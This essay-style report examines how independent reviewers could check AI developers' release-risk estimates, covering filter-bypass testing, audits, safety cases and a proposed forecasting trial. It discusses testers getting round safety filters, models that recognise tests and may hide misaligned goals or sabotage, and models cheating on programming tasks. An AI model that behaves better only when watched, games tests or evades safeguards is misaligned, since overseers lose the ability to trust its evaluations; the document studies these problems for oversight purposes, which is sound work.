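Multiplying the three assumptions gives the expected number of incidents, which is close to the chance of at least one when the number is this small. The reviewer expects fewer criminals to try than the developer does, so the disagreement is about the safeguards. The developer hired 20 testers for a day each, and two got round the filters, but the reviewer thinks criminals would keep trying for weeks and learn from each other.

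A better test would give 20 new testers two weeks each with the exact version the company plans to release, and pay those who succeed. The developer's assumption implies about two successes and the reviewer's about ten. If six succeed and both teams adopt that 30 percent success rate, the developer's estimate rises to about 6 percent and the reviewer's falls to about 5 percent. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1, and the developer's estimate is now the higher one.

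Six of the twenty testers succeeded, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent. The developer's estimate of 10 percent falls just below that range, and the reviewer's 50 percent is near the top of it. Both teams also assumed that 1 percent of the groups that got through would cause a serious incident, which nobody has tested. If the true figure is 3 percent, both revised estimates are about three times too low. The chief executive should ask about the assumptions the teams share as well as the ones they dispute.

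OpenAI at first thought that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and further evaluations led it to conclude that Astra did.

### What doesn't transfer easily

A road agency can compare a new road with hundreds of old ones, but an AI company has far fewer past releases, and its newest model may have abilities that none of the others had. The company can partly solve this problem by breaking the question into smaller ones. Even if no earlier release resembles Astra, the company can record how long each of its filters lasted before somebody bypassed it, and how often users found an ability that testers had missed. In the invented example, such a record would help with the second assumption but not the third. It could also make a new filter look better than it is, because people attacking earlier filters had weaker AI tools.

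#### Tests the developer controls

Outside reviewers often depend on the developer to tell them what went wrong. Anthropic privately told METR about two problems that METR might otherwise never have discovered: an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed on 4 percent of them, and one of its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems. METR then thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

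Embedded assessors can check more for themselves if their access is wide enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, accused OpenAI of limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. A company could avoid such disputes by agreeing on the forecast questions first, then giving assessors the access they need to answer them.

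The outside team should also choose some of the tests and run them itself. Even then, outsiders can't currently confirm that the model the inspectors tested is the one the company released, as Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. Tang compares this with operating systems, where each component has a digital fingerprint that outsiders can check. A fingerprint of the tested model would solve this problem, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were any good.

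#### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. METR was uncertain about this claim, partly because it expected models to recognise that the test scenarios were artificial.

Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden tendency. If 95 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones pass a test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If dangerous models can recognise the test and 80 percent of them pass it, the chance after a pass is still about 9 percent. Two honest reviewers who disagree about whether dangerous models can recognise the test could therefore see the same result and reach estimates that differ by a factor of about four.

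None of the three practices removes the problem that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Reviewers can give more weight to records of real work inside the company, which the model is less likely to mistake for a test, and can measure whether its behaviour changes as the tests become more realistic. If they still can't tell how the model behaves outside tests, they should say so and give a wide range. An independent estimate is then useful mainly because it keeps the company from treating a clean test result as stronger evidence than it is.

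#### Short schedules

Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review, with six people working roughly a day a week for three months. Working full time, they might have finished in about three weeks. That is still a long time for a company with a launch date, and it doesn't include a reply from the developer or a second round.

Most of the work can start earlier. The outside team could make its first estimate when the company's staff begin using the model, then update only the forecasts that new evidence affects. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment for similar reasons. OpenAI has said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reviewers might therefore have a draft argument to examine before the model is finished.

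Starting early also has a drawback, because a team reviewing a model before release should expect to be less certain. METR could take reassurance from the weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident, and a team working before release won't have that evidence.

#### Harms without a price

The Pentagon can compare cost estimates in dollars. For an AI release, two teams can compare their probabilities for an event such as an epidemic or a country losing control of its power grid, even though there is no agreed price for either. The company has to say which events it is trying to prevent and, for each one, the probability at which it would stop a release.

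Companies have been reluctant to commit to numerical limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 0 percent on whether it states the developer's risk tolerance in numbers. A company that sets its limit only after seeing the estimates can choose one that the model already meets.

### Delay and false alarms

In the invented example, suppose that delaying release by two weeks to build better filters would cost the company $15 million in lost sales and lower the chance of a serious incident from 5 to 2 percent. The delay would be worth it if an incident would do at least $500 million of damage on average ($15 million divided by 0.03). However, other people would suffer most of that damage, so a company that counted only its own losses would often release too early. The calculation leaves out people who would benefit from having the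 model sooner, such as security staff who could use it to fix flaws before criminals found them.

False alarms may make up a larger share of warnings about AI releases than they did at the Pentagon. Only a quarter of the cost analysts' warnings were false alarms, partly because so many of the estimates were too low. Suppose only 10 of every 100 AI releases were much riskier than the company thought, and reviewers were as accurate as the cost analysts, catching 75 percent of those releases and wrongly flagging 12 percent of the rest. They would raise seven or eight correct warnings and about 11 false ones. If each false alarm delayed a release by two weeks, the delays would total about 22 weeks.

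That could be worth accepting to catch seven dangerous releases, but staff would see that most warnings were false alarms and might start to ignore them, as NASA's managers did with the foam. A company can limit the harm from false alarms by making a specific test the usual response to a warning, as in the example, so that most false alarms lead to days of testing instead of a cancelled launch.

### Published proposals for audits and safety case reviews

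Several published proposals contain parts of this procedure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case before a major decision and an independent third party reviews it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, the developer's own team attacks the argument first and outsiders attack it later, with revisions after each stage. This should improve the argument, but like a murder board that rehearses a witness, it also gives the developer's team practice at answering critics, even if the model is no safer. The last reviewers should therefore be new to the case and should see the earlier objections as well as the polished answers.

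The methods are also new. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that none of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had been formally peer reviewed, and attributes this to the field's short timeframes.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audit findings would lapse automatically when their main assumptions stopped being true. The paper also proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency.

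They acknowledge that audits could turn into a checkbox exercise, as the Nimrod safety case did. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies, so they know the work well but also stand to gain if more audits are done. Audits and scored forecasts would complement each other. An auditor can establish that a company followed its safety policy, but a company that did so might still have misjudged the risk, and only a record of its forecasts would show that.

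Other critics doubt that outside evaluators can be independent or keep up with AI development. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers still decide who tests their models, what the testers see and what they can publish, and sometimes give testers extremely little time. They look at ways to separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator, as Norway partly does by having its finance ministry select the consultants who can review projects. They also think most proposals focus too much on catastrophes and neglect everyday uses, such as screening job applicants. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

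Governments have started to act anyway. As Kalkar and colleagues describe, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state recognise verification organisations but doesn't require companies to use one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test models before deployment. An annual or six-monthly audit could easily miss a particular release, whereas a body that tested every model before deployment could inform the decision to release it.

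Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify* that acting too soon could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious dangers. Companies could partly resolve this dilemma by testing a review procedure before any government makes it compulsory.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

The obvious test would be to see whether companies that use the procedure have fewer serious incidents. Suppose 10 percent of releases lead to a serious incident under ordinary review, and the added review halves that to 5 percent. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of releases needed in each group is roughly:

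(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. If all the companies together made 40 comparable releases a year, they would need more than 21 years to reach 860 releases. Studying rarer incidents would require many more releases. To distinguish a rate of 1 percent from 0.5 percent, researchers would need almost 4,700 in each group.

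The count could also mislead people in the meantime. A company that reviews its models more carefully will probably monitor them more carefully too, and may report more incidents than a careless competitor.

### A feasible trial

Researchers could learn much faster by studying forecasts, because each release can supply dozens. For every release, an outside group would write about 40 questions that it could settle within 90 days, such as:

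- Will an outsider publish a working way round the cyberattack filter within 30 days?
- Will users find a dangerous ability that the company's tests missed?
- Will the company have to withdraw the model or change its instructions within two weeks?
- Will the model cheat in more than 5 percent of attempts at a new set of programming tasks?

The company would first forecast the answer to every question. A computer would then randomly assign half the questions to ordinary review, a second look by the company's own safety staff. The other half would get the added review: a separate outside estimate, a short pre-mortem and an attack by the panel. Both groups should get the same number of review hours, so that extra time can't explain any difference in the results. The company would then make a final forecast for every question, and researchers would compare how much the Brier scores improved in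 each group.

If the improvements had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the added review improved the average score by 0.03 more than ordinary review did, the trial would need about 390 questions in each group, or about 20 releases in total. Several companies together might reach that in a year if they included smaller updates like the one to GPT-4o. The two-minute warning to security officials improved their scores by only 0.017, and detecting an effect that small would take about 60 releases. Both release counts are somewhat low, because one surprise about a model can affect the answers to many questions at once.

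Ideas would also spread between the groups. An engineer who discovers during the added review that the model recognises tests will think differently about every other question. The researchers could reduce this by assigning related questions to the same group, and any remaining spread would make the added review look less useful than it was. If a reviewer found a serious danger, the decision maker would have to hear about it immediately, whichever group the question was in. Questions about possible catastrophes should always get the added review and stay outside the trial, where they couldn't be scored within 90 days anyway.

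The company shouldn't write or settle the questions, because it could pick easy ones or change what they measure. The second happened by accident when OpenAI dropped its risk rating for persuasion. The researchers could also assign the pre-mortem and the panel separately, so that some questions got only one of them and the company would learn which was worth its staff's time.

As well as checking the forecasts' accuracy, the researchers would need to record whether the company changed a safeguard, ran another test or moved a launch date. Experts who didn't know which review each question had received would judge whether the change was sensible. The added review might make the forecasts much more accurate without changing any model's launch date or safeguards. The company would then be treating its reviewers much as the Pentagon treated its cost analysts.
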